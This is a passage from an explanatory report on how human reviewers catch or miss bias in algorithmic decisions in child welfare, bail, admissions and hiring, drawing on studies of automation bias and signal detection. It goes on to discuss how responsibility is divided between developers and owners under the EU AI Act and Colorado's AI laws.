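A software fault then created an accidental experiment, which De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) analysed in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. The program sometimes retrieved records incorrectly, often reading them as zero, so staff saw some scores that were too high or too low. The researchers later worked out the correct scores and found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Staff decisions had changed markedly after the tool was introduced, so they weren't simply ignoring it.

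This is good evidence that reviewers can catch faulty scores, though most of the errors were small. It is weaker evidence about bias, because the errors came from a data fault rather than from prejudice in old records, and the researchers found that introducing the tool did not significantly change racial disparities.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the staff's decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child with a score of 15 or more. The gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated was 20 percentage points under the hypothetical policy and 9 points in the actual decisions. The county then supplied better data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) recalculated the figures in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in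 Algorithmic Decisions"*. The table shows the corrected shares for both the policy and the actual decisions.

| | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone (imaginary policy) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Staff with the tool, 2016–18 | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Staff before the tool, 2015–16 | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |

Staff told the researchers that the tool scored families too high if they had a long history with public agencies. Black families more often have such a history. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (GroupLens, 2022), an account by one of the researchers, quotes a staff member as saying that "if you're poor and you're on welfare, you're gonna score higher". Staff used the records to understand a family's present situation, and might disregard a prison term from ten years ago. A few tried to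 reduce racial disparities, but most said the smaller gap was a side effect of considering the whole case.

The smaller gap doesn't prove that staff recognised biased scores. If they had reversed 30% of the tool's decisions at random, for Black and white children alike, they would have investigated 57.2% of Black children (70% of the 67.9% whom the tool selected, plus 30% of the 32.1% whom it didn't) and 50.0% of white children. The gap would have been 7.2 percentage points, almost exactly the same as under the staff's actual decisions.

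They did disagree with the tool about that often, for roughly 35% of Black children in the original data. Reviewers who give a biased tool only moderate weight will dilute its bias, whether or not they can tell which scores are biased. The software fault is better evidence of skill, because people overriding at random would have overridden right and wrong scores equally often.

The last row of the table shows that the gap was about as wide before staff began using the tool, so they seem to have kept it from widening an existing disparity. Whether a 7-point gap is unfair depends on how many children in each group needed help, which these figures don't measure.

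The tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate than the staff in the original data, but 2 points less accurate in the corrected data. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which was better.

A more recent randomised trial, *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), suggests that child-protection workers can do better with an algorithm than without one. Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children suffered more harm than others when workers decided without the algorithm, and those disparities halved when workers had it. The algorithm also helped workers reduce their disproportionate investigation of Black children with low scores.

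### Judges who widened the gap

Overrides can also make decisions less equal. Cheng and colleagues contrast their findings with Alex Albright's 2019 study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where a reform gave judges a default recommendation that depended on a risk score. The judges' final decisions were more racially unequal than both the recommendations and the judges' decisions before the reform.

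Judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. For example, suppose a tool recommends releasing 70 of every 100 defendants in each group without bail money. If judges overrule 10 of those recommendations for white defendants and 20 for Black defendants, 60% of white defendants and 50% of Black defendants are released without bail money. Location added to the disparity because, as De-Arteaga and colleagues note, judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more.

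*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac of felony sentencing in Virginia. Higher risk scores led to longer sentences, but judges were lenient to young defendants with high scores and used the scores less as time went on. The tool didn't bring the gains in public safety that its designers had expected.

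It's hard to say whether the judges' leniency toward young offenders was a correction. If the only aim is to predict reoffending, the judges were discarding useful information. But many people think young offenders are less to blame, and on that view the judges were applying a standard that the score left out.

### Admissions officers who didn't follow the score

Lee and colleagues also ran their own experiment, at a selective American university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. They built two models that predicted an applicant's chance of admission. The models used the same kinds of information and were about equally accurate, but the researchers had trained one on a single year of past decisions and the other on two. Each model scored applicants from 1 to 10, and the two scores differed for 73% of them. For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers chose at random which score the admissions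 officers would see.

If officers followed the scores, applicants would have done better when officers happened to see the higher score. The difference was 0.42 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The researchers can rule out an effect much larger than one percentage point.

Even one extra percentage point would have improved the chances of the applicants on whom the models disagreed by about a quarter, because the university admitted only about 4% of them.

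The result shows that officers were not copying the score, but they may have paid it little attention. The university used the score to help officers decide which applications to read first, never as a cut-off. The experiment also did not test whether officers correct bias. If both models had scored applicants from poor schools too low, comparing them would not have revealed the bias.

Some professionals follow the software's recommendations closely. Prison staff in Catalonia use the RisCanvi system to assess the risk that inmates will reoffend. According to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, they agree with it 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of its positive predictions are correct. In the researchers' simulation of that process, the reviewer sees the system's assessment first, then presses a button to confirm or change it, without recording a separate judgment.

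### Why the results differ

Expertise may explain the difference, but the evidence is mixed. Most of Wilson's participants were not professional recruiters, whereas the field studies involved people doing their own jobs. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of a child-abuse hotline, found that less experienced staff followed the algorithm's scores more closely than senior staff who had worked without it. Yet Wilson and colleagues found that hiring experience made no detectable difference, although taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand may have made choices less stereotyped. The European professionals and the Kentucky judges were also experienced, but a discriminatory AI still influenced the professionals, and the judges added a disparity of their own.

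Access to extra information fits the results better. Wilson's participants had only résumés of similar quality, and Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately trained their models on the same facts the professionals would see. In Allegheny County, by contrast, staff knew what the caller had said and could look up the records behind the score, so they might notice when the two didn't match. The admissions officers had recommendation letters and school counsellors' reports, which the models lacked. A reviewer with independent information can form an opinion without relying on the score. That opinion may still be prejudiced, and Kentucky's judges also knew more about defendants than a risk score could show.

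The stakes were also very different. Wilson's participants received $8.65 whoever they picked. A hotline worker who makes a mistake may leave a child in danger or put a blameless family through an investigation, so they probably think harder. High stakes could also make people afraid to override a recommendation, but Cheng and colleagues found that supervisors in Allegheny County overruled mandatory investigations for 21% of the children concerned, even though they had to document their reasons.

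Some of the difference comes from how researchers measure correction. In a simulated task, they can make the candidates equally qualified and treat any racial preference as bias, but they can't do this with real families. They also used different baselines. Wilson and colleagues compared people's choices with the choices people made unaided, while the main Allegheny comparison was with the tool acting alone. Compared with the AI alone, Wilson's participants also reduced bias, because they favoured white candidates 90% of the time when the severely biased AI did so 100% of the time.

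The two studies still differ when both are compared with decisions made without AI. Wilson's participants moved most of the way from their unaided choices towards those of the severely biased AI. In Allegheny County, the racial gap stayed close to its level before the tool was introduced, although the tool alone would have more than doubled it. This before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment because other things in the county may have changed at the same time.

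The field evidence is also getting old. The Allegheny data end in 2018 and the admissions data in 2022, and both sets of reviewers saw a score. A language model can instead write a fluent paragraph explaining why an applicant should be rejected, and none of these field studies tested whether reviewers would be as independent after reading such an explanation.

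## Why do reviewers miss bias, and what helps them catch it?

A recruiter may approve a biased recommendation because she trusts the software, has only a minute for each file, or has a manager who dislikes overrides. She may also have the same bias herself. Sometimes she has made no mistake, because the bias is a pattern across hundreds of applicants and nothing is wrong in the file she is reading. Fixing one of these problems often doesn't fix the others.

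### Trusting the machine

Automation bias leads people to act on a machine's bad advice and to overlook problems it didn't flag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes both kinds of error in aviation and monitoring work. In hiring, a recruiter might interview a weak candidate because the tool ranked him first, and never open the application of a strong candidate it ranked ninetieth.

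Psychologists mostly explain automation bias as misplaced attention, according to Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. It is affected by tiredness, workload, screen design and whether the reviewer will have to answer for the outcome. Expertise gives limited protection. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly, whatever the radiologists' experience. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, experienced tutors were wrong 66% of the time when the AI's label was wrong, and people recruited online were wrong 76% of the time. Participants who saw no AI suggestions did better on the same questions.

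A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that reviewers trust a system blindly. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed it in 95% of cases. But if 95% of a system's recommendations are right, a perfect reviewer will also agree with it 95% of the time. It is more important to check whether the recommendations that reviewers reject are the wrong ones.

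People also accept bad advice because disagreeing is more work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. Some participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while others also had to find the right one. Those with the extra task made fewer corrections. Many owners create the same incentive when they ask reviewers to justify an override but not an agreement.

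The kind of error made a bigger difference. Participants caught 82% of slips such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or row, but only 31% of errors they couldn't recognise without understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure. A biased recommendation is probably more like this last kind, because every fact on the recruiter's screen may be accurate and the mistake may lie in what raises a candidate's score.

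### Targets, permission and loyalty

The EDPS's 2025 paper adopts four conditions for effective oversight from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), by Sterz and colleagues. Reviewers need a way to intervene, enough information to judge the output, the freedom to act on their own judgment, and intentions that fit the job.

Owners can undermine these conditions without changing the software. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared the income welfare recipients declared with their tax records and often issued a debt notice when the two didn't match. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but management rewarded the number they issued, and many employees processed them without a proper review.

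From 2014 to 2019, job centres in Poland used a program that sorted unemployed people into three categories with different levels of support. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear rules for when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. Even without a ban, a reviewer may worry about the consequences of overriding a recommendation that later proves right.

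Time pressure may also make reviewers miss bias, but the evidence is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, notes that earlier experiments had conflicting results on whether time limits make automation bias worse, and that the effect may depend on the task.

Reviewers' own prejudices affected their choices in the hiring and lending experiments. Reviewers may also adopt their employer's priorities. The EDPS notes that the professionals in the European experiment tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, even when those interests were only implicit. A lender's staff are unlikely to correct a bias they think is profitable.

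### A pattern that no single file shows

A careful, unprejudiced reviewer with plenty of time can still miss bias. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that nobody can establish bias from a single decision, only from a track record.

A recruiter would have to tally the results of about 370 files from each group to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant gap between the earlier hiring tool's selection rates of 30% and 21%. If twenty recruiters share the 2,000 applicants, each sees only about 50 from each group.

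Reviewers can miss bias when no single decision looks wrong. If a tool breaks near-ties in favour of group A, for example, a reviewer can defend each decision on its own.

### Skill and reluctance

When recommendations do contain recognisable errors, signal detection theory separates a reviewer's skill from her willingness to disagree. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people looking for inaccurate and unfair outputs. In this theory, each recommendation arouses some suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong ones arouse more on average, but some correct ones arouse more than some wrong ones, so she has to choose a cut-off and override whatever exceeds it.

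The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong recommendations that she overrides. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of sound recommendations that she overrides. Her sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d prime", is:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is about 0.84 and z(20%) is about −0.84. A reviewer who overrides at random has equal H and F, so her d' is zero.

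Suppose she reviews 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong.

| Reviewer | H | F | d' | Errors caught, of 50 | Sound recommendations overturned, of 950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 40 | 190 |
| More reluctant to override | 52% | 5% | 1.68 | 26 | 48 |
| More skilled | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 40 | 48 |

A target or a hostile manager can turn the reviewer in the top row into the one in the middle row. She can still tell good recommendations from bad equally well, but she has to be more suspicious before she acts. Only better information or training can produce the reviewer in the bottom row.

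Reluctance to override isn't always bad. The reviewer in the middle row misses 14 more errors than the one in the top row, but overrides 142 fewer sound recommendations. Catching those 14 errors may justify the 142 needless overrides if an override merely sends a file for a second look, but probably doesn't if it stops a benefit that someone is entitled to. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to this choice, because a reviewer who never overrides anything, and so catches no errors, is right 95% of the time here, compared with 80% for the reviewer in the top row.

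In the emissions experiment, having to supply the right figure seems to have moved participants' cut-off for rejecting a figure. They let more errors through but also "corrected" fewer sound figures, and their accuracy was unchanged in the full statistical model. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but four of the seven figures that Beck and colleagues scored were wrong. If owners hired sceptics to review a system where only one recommendation in twenty is wrong, the same scepticism could do more harm than good.

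Warnings may also change how readily reviewers reject AI output without making them better at telling biased output from sound output. The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to enable reviewers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier fear that developers will treat this as a duty to display a notice, and that measures against automation bias could make people discount good recommendations. An owner who counts only caught errors won't see when reviewers reject good recommendations. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that any test of reviewers must also measure whether they leave correct output alone.

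Prejudice can also affect the cut-off. Suppose the 50 errors are wrongful rejections, 25 in each group, and the reviewer's d' is 1.68 for both. If she uses the top row's cut-off for group A and the middle row's for group B, she will overturn 20 of the wrongful rejections in group A and 13 in group B. She recognises talent equally well in both groups, but she wants more proof before she overrules the machine for someone from B.

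### Fewer errors, but harder ones

Better software can make a reviewer's job harder. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) tested 801 volunteers untrained in comparing faces. They used four commercial algorithms to find pairs of different people whom the software would accept as the same person. Each volunteer judged 12 pairs chosen with one of the algorithms. Nine pairs showed different people, and three showed the same person on different days.

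The researchers grouped the false matches by the strictest setting at which the software still made them. At the loosest setting, the software wrongly matches one in 1,000 pairs of different people, and at the strictest one tested, one in 100,000. Volunteers missed 8.5% of the false matches in the loosest group and 21% in the strictest. Throughout, they also rejected a third of the genuine matches, counting "not sure" as a rejection. Their d', a measure of how well they told genuine matches from false ones, fell from 1.81 to 1.24. As the setting gets stricter, the software stops making the easy mistakes, so the false matches that still reach the reviewer are mostly lookalikes.

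The stricter setting is still safer overall. In a million comparisons of different people, the loosest setting produces about 1,000 false matches. If reviewers miss 8.5% of them, 85 get through. The strictest setting produces about ten, and if reviewers miss 21% of them, about two get through. But a reviewer who did well on the easy errors won't necessarily catch those two, and in police work, missing them could lead to wrongful arrests.

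At the strictest setting, volunteers' d' also varied with the algorithm, from 1.06 with one to 1.44 with another, although the algorithms themselves were comparably accurate. An owner choosing between products with similar error rates should therefore test them with the people who will review the matches.

Real reviewers might do better than these volunteers if they have training. They might also do worse, because they often work from poorer photographs and usually know what the algorithm decided, which the volunteers didn't. The researchers did not compare results by the race of the people pictured, so the experiment doesn't show whether people catch errors equally well for all races.

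### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

Reviewers can limit automation bias by recording their own decision before they see the software's. *AI Watchdog* (2026), summarizing earlier experiments, reports that in one-off decisions, making people commit first or withholding information for a while reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do. But three such measures failed in an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, and they failed particularly among participants who did not enjoy effortful thinking.

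Recording a reviewer's decision before she sees the machine's also lets the owner measure how the machine influences her. The owner can count how often she switched from a right answer to the machine's wrong one, and how often she corrected her own mistake after seeing the machine's answer. Without that first decision on record, nobody can tell whether a reviewer who matches the machine agreed with it or just deferred to it.

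Committing to a decision before seeing the AI's score won't remove a reviewer's own prejudices. It might have protected the participants in Wilson's résumé experiment, who chose evenly between white and other candidates for high-status jobs when they had no AI. But the German professionals who disfavoured Italians would have brought that preference to their first decision. Reading every file before seeing the score also takes much of the time the owner bought the tool to save, so the method suits decisions that are few and serious.

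### Explanations and confidence scores

Explanations have helped reviewers less than hoped. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* summarises a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. The human-AI teams were no more accurate with explanations than when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The EDPS describes a study in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple, readable explanation.

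In five studies with 731 participants, also cited in *AI Watchdog*, explanations did reduce overreliance, but only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. The recruiter can check an explanation such as "no forklift licence on file" by opening the application, but "low predicted commitment" gives her nothing to check.

An explanation of one score can't reveal a gap between groups, so some researchers also show reviewers information about the system's bias. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), participants made parole decisions alone, with an AI, and with an AI plus a visual display of its possible ethnic bias. The paper reports that the display made decisions fairer, whereas a warning about discrimination had no visible effect in the European hiring and lending experiment. Perhaps a visual display at the moment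 of decision works better than a general warning.

Even a reviewer who knows that a tool underrates group B doesn't know which members it has underrated. If she raises all their scores, she will change some that were accurate, and she will be treating people differently because of their group, which may be unlawful. Reviewers may also misread the figures. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026), 35 human-resources employees and 35 job seekers used a dashboard of fairness measures to look for bias and, as the title suggests, missed some of it.

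Confidence scores can help people decide when to trust a model. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on estimating house prices in which the scores helped, but Sterz and colleagues call the benefits inconsistent. How useful the scores are against bias depends on the case. If two candidates are practically tied, showing the uncertainty would stop a recruiter from reading meaning into a one-point difference. If the model has learned from managers who underrated group B, it may be very confident even when it is wrong about a member of that group.

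### Planted errors and training

Reviewers who rarely see an error stop expecting one. In security screening, Threat Image Projection inserts fake dangerous items into X-ray images at unpredictable times, and screeners learn immediately whether they caught them. The EDPS suggests similar checks for people who review automated decisions.

The effect of seeing a failure may wear off quickly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised an AI agent whose work sometimes contained defects with no outward sign. Immediately after a visible failure, participants resolved 12 of 24 such defects. When one correct task came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. These numbers are small, but they suggest that owners would have to plant errors often. Participants were also confident after missing a defect, and seeing the result of the previous round didn't lower their confidence. This is a reason not to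 rely on reviewers' own opinion of their skill.

Planted cases let an owner measure H and F because the right answers are known in advance, but a reliable estimate needs a fair number of them. A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 planted errors has an observed hit rate of 80%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. Catching an obviously missing score shows that a reviewer is paying attention, but not that she would notice the tool undervaluing part-time work.

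The evidence on training is mixed. The EDPS cites research in which people who met system failures during training showed less automation bias afterwards, and Darapaneni and colleagues also recommend practice on cases that are known to be wrong. However, *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) cites a 2010 review which concluded that training alone doesn't prevent the errors that automation bias causes. In the emissions experiment, participants whose first three figures were all wrong did no better on the next seven than those whose first three were right. They had to notice the errors for themselves, so practice probably needs feedback. They also had trouble with the conceptual errors, which suggests teaching reviewers what the job, benefit or loan requires, as well as telling them to be alert.

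### The implicit association test

Some training is meant to change reviewers' own stereotypes. In Wilson and colleagues' résumé experiment, about half the participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates, and the others took it afterwards. In this version of the test, which takes about five minutes, people sort words and pictures into categories as fast as they can, and their speed indicates how strongly they associate race with social status.

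People who took the test first were up to 13% more likely to make choices that defied stereotypes. For high-status jobs, preference for Black candidates rose by 13.0% and for Hispanic candidates by 12.7%. For low-status jobs, preference for Asian candidates fell by 12.6%. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) described this as a 13% drop in bias, which overstates the evidence. The order of the tasks had a statistically significant effect that depended on job status, but none of the direct comparisons between the two orders was significant.

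It isn't clear why the test would help. Participants' scores on it didn't predict their choices, so it may just have reminded them of race, or let them guess what the experiment was about. They chose candidates in the same session, so we don't know whether the effect would last until the following week. The researchers report no sign that the test made people less inclined to follow the AI. The test takes five minutes, so an owner could reasonably try it, but would need to measure the results.

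### Second reviewers and protected time

A second reviewer helps most if neither reviewer knows what the other decided. Suppose two reviewers like the one in the top row of the table, each with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 20%, make their mistakes independently. If either can override a recommendation, they catch 48 of the 50 errors but overturn 342 sound recommendations. If both must agree to an override, they catch 32 errors and overturn 38 sound recommendations. This is better on both counts than the single reluctant reviewer, who catches 26 errors and overturns 48 sound recommendations.

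Real pairs will do less well because their mistakes aren't independent. Both reviewers may have seen the same recommendation or share the same prejudice. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between people who have seen the same AI suggestion can make their work look better than it is. The EDPS recommends having a second person check critical decisions, either after the first or in parallel. Parallel review costs more but keeps the first opinion from influencing the second.

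The evidence that extra time helps reviewers is limited. In the emissions experiment, people who spent longer caught more errors once the researchers controlled for other factors, but they also changed more figures that were right. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants who found a defect tended to have spent longer on the task, but noticing something odd may have slowed them down. Neither result shows that giving hurried reviewers more time would make them better. The chance of a small bonus for accuracy had no clear effect on Beck's participants.

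Too little time can make the job impossible. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak and concentrate on that, or to look closely at borderline grades. An owner with few reviewers could do the same, as long as someone also checks a sample of the AI's confident decisions, which may reflect a learned prejudice.

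### What a reviewer can do with one case

Suppose a payroll clerk applies for a job and the tool gives the application a low score. If the software allows it, the recruiter should read the application against the job's requirements before looking at the score, and note whether she would interview the applicant. Then she can check the evidence behind the score, such as whether the system read the dates correctly or whether a qualification is missing, and ask the applicant about anything unclear.

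Her reason should name the evidence. "Strong candidate" is of little use to anyone who checks the decision later. They can verify a reason such as "Job asks for three years of payroll work, applicant has five, low score seems to come from a gap in 2024", and it points to a feature of the tool that may be harming other people. It would also help if she recorded a short reason when she agrees with the tool, so that agreeing isn't always easier.

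A reviewer should override the AI's decision if the evidence supports a different one. A reviewer without the authority to do so can record her disagreement and pass the case to someone who has it.

She may also notice that this is the third woman with a career break to get a low score this week. That is a reason to report her suspicion, with the file numbers, to whoever can see the results for all applicants, but not to approve the next such woman regardless of her application. She needs much less evidence to report a suspicion than to override a decision, since a false alarm takes a colleague an hour or two of counting.

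## How is responsibility divided between developers and owners?

Suppose the company with the hiring tool finds that group B's impact ratio is 0.70 and asks the developer to explain. The developer replies that the model finds qualified people equally well in both groups, and that the company chose the threshold. The company answers that it can't inspect the model and bought it because the developer called it fair. Both can add that a recruiter approved every rejection.

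The developer and the company each have a point, because the developer's model produced the difference in scores, but the company's threshold determined the resulting ratio of selection rates. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, selection rates of 30% for group A and 21% for group B mean that the model scores group B a little over a quarter of a standard deviation lower on average. If the company lowered its threshold until 60% of group A passed, about 49% of group B would pass, and the ratio would be 0.81, just enough to meet the four-fifths rule. If it raised the threshold until 10% of group A passed, only about 6% of group B would pass, and the ratio would be 0.59.

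Proving who is at fault requires both the developer's knowledge of the model and the owner's records, but neither company has much reason to help the other prove it.

### The moral crumple zone

When the developer and the owner blame each other, both may find it convenient to blame the reviewer instead. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone buckles in a crash to protect the people inside, and the blamed person similarly protects the reputation of the technology and the companies behind it. Elish's examples include the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which partly melted down in 1979, and the pilots of Air France flight 447, who lost control in 2009 after the autopilot suddenly disconnected and they had to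 fly the plane themselves.

People who review AI decisions can easily be blamed for a system's mistakes. In Detroit, the police chief and the technology companies blamed investigators for a false face match. Corrêa and colleagues call reviewers "the last and weakest link in the oversight chain". They also cite evidence that people lose skills when they rely on automation, so a reviewer may become less able to step in the longer she does the job.

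Some reviewers deserve blame, such as a recruiter who approves an obvious mistake despite having plenty of time, the full records and the authority to override the software. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" applies when a person's blame is out of proportion to their control. The owner and the developer usually have most of the control, so a fair division of responsibility has to begin with them.

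### The EU's division of duties

The EU's AI Act gives separate duties to the developers and owners of "high-risk" systems, which include many uses of AI in hiring, lending, education and policing. Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The developer can build in features for this, such as a stop button, or specify measures for the owner to put in place. The instructions for use must describe either kind of measure.

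Article 14 is stricter about software that identifies people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Owners may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can exempt police, migration and border work where lawmakers consider this requirement disproportionate.

The owner's main duty, under Article 26(2), is to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Time isn't one of the listed requirements. An owner that gave recruiters 15 seconds for each file would probably struggle to show that it had supported them, but the Act leaves that open to interpretation.

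Corrêa and colleagues object that the developer must choose the oversight measures without knowing much about where customers will use the system. The owner knows who the applicants are and how busy the recruiters will be, but the Act mostly requires it to carry out the developer's plan. For example, a developer might have the tool display a warning whenever a score is close to the threshold. An employer with 50 applicants could investigate each warning, while one with 50,000 might get more warnings than its recruiters could read.

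The Act doesn't generally require developers and owners to work together on this before launch. Developers must monitor their systems after release, so they may eventually hear about the problem. Corrêa and colleagues want the two to talk before the owner first uses the system.

### When an owner becomes the developer

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, an owner takes on the developer's duties if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another AI system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. If the owner has put its name or trademark on the system, the two companies can agree by contract to divide the duties differently.

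The Act defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the developer did not foresee or plan in its original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. An employer that moves the threshold within the range given in the instructions probably hasn't made a substantial modification, but one that retrains the model on its own staff records may have. An employer that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants has probably given it a new, high-risk purpose, which also makes the employer legally the developer.

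The original developer then no longer counts as the developer of that system, but it must still give the new one the necessary information and reasonable technical access. It can avoid this duty by stating clearly in advance that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. If a chatbot company does so, the employer can end up with all of a developer's duties while knowing very little of what the company knows about the system.

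### Postponed to December 2027

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. For stand-alone systems such as hiring tools, they were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July, Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), this was mainly because the technical standards were late, so companies had no settled way to show that they complied. For AI used as a safety component in regulated products, such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

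Many older systems will be exempt from the duties even then. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by another law firm, explains that the requirements will cover a stand-alone system on the market before the December date only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Cooley adds that the exemption applies to a type and model, not to individual copies. A developer that sells its first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same tool to new customers for years without meeting the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities, however, have to comply by 2 August 2030.

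This exemption could discourage repairs. Suppose a developer learns in 2028 that an old tool underrates women. If fixing it takes a significant redesign, the developer will have to meet all the requirements for high-risk systems, which it could avoid by leaving the tool alone. Discrimination law and the GDPR still apply to old tools, so leaving the bias in place is also risky, but usually only if someone detects it and complains.

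The AI Act also doesn't settle who pays when a biased decision harms someone. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make claims for such harm easier to bring, but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) reports renewed calls for liability rules and discusses the gap with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. For now, an affected person has to rely on existing liability and discrimination laws, which differ between countries.

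### Colorado drops its duty of care

Colorado's 2024 AI law would have given both developers and owners a duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. Owners would also have had to run risk-management programmes and assess their systems' impact. Governor Jared Polis signed the law but complained that it was too complex. After several attempts to amend it, the legislature repealed it in May 2026, before it had taken effect. EPIC, a privacy group that supports state regulation of AI, criticises the loss of these protections in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026).

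The replacement, SB 26-189, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and mostly requires companies to share information. It covers software that "materially influences" important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, insurance and health care, with exemptions for some industries. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), a law firm's guide, the developer must give the owner documentation of the system's intended uses, harmful uses, known limitations and, as far as it knows them, the categories of training data. The documentation must also explain how to monitor the system and review its output. The developer must notify the owner of any update that may affect performance.

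The owner must tell people that it uses the system. If the outcome is adverse, the owner has 30 days to explain the decision and the system's role in it. The affected person can then ask the owner to correct inaccurate data and, where commercially reasonable, to arrange a meaningful human review.

A developer only has to disclose the limitations it knows about. Since the legislature also dropped the impact assessments, a developer that has never compared results by group could truthfully report no known bias. The 2024 law would have given both the developer and the owner a stronger reason to check for bias.

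### Dividing the blame by fault

Only the state attorney general can enforce SB 26-189, but people can still sue under Colorado's older discrimination laws. Under the new law, courts divide liability in those cases according to each company's relative fault. Suppose a court awards a rejected applicant $100,000 and finds the developer 70% at fault for training the model on biased ratings, and the owner 30% at fault for ignoring a documented warning. The developer's share is then $70,000 and the owner's is $30,000.

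The law also voids contract terms that shift one company's liability for discrimination to the other or indemnify a company for its own conduct. Without this rule, a large developer could offer a small employer a standard contract that makes the employer bear all the liability.

The developer may still be able to shift some liability through its documentation, because it generally isn't liable when an owner uses the system outside its intended or documented use. Suppose the manual tells employers not to reject anyone until a recruiter has read the whole application. The developer sells the tool to companies that receive thousands of applications a week, and knows that they bought it to avoid reading them all. If one of these companies is sued, the developer will cite the manual. A court should ask whether customers could realistically follow the instruction. If it doesn't, the manual will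 shift liability to the owner much as the forbidden contract term would.

### xAI's lawsuit

A lawsuit could delay the new law. In April 2026 the AI company xAI sued to block the 2024 law, claiming it violated constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection. The US Justice Department moved to join the case, and Colorado's attorney general agreed to hold off enforcement. The court's order also covers the new law, and it protects companies from enforcement over anything they do until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's next request for a preliminary injunction.

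According to Davis Wright Tremaine, xAI signalled in May that it would request an injunction, and it had until 11 June to do so. The January start date stands unless the court grants the injunction. EPIC points out that the legislature has removed many of the provisions xAI objected to, so some or all of xAI's claims may now be moot.

### Is a software supplier the employer's agent?

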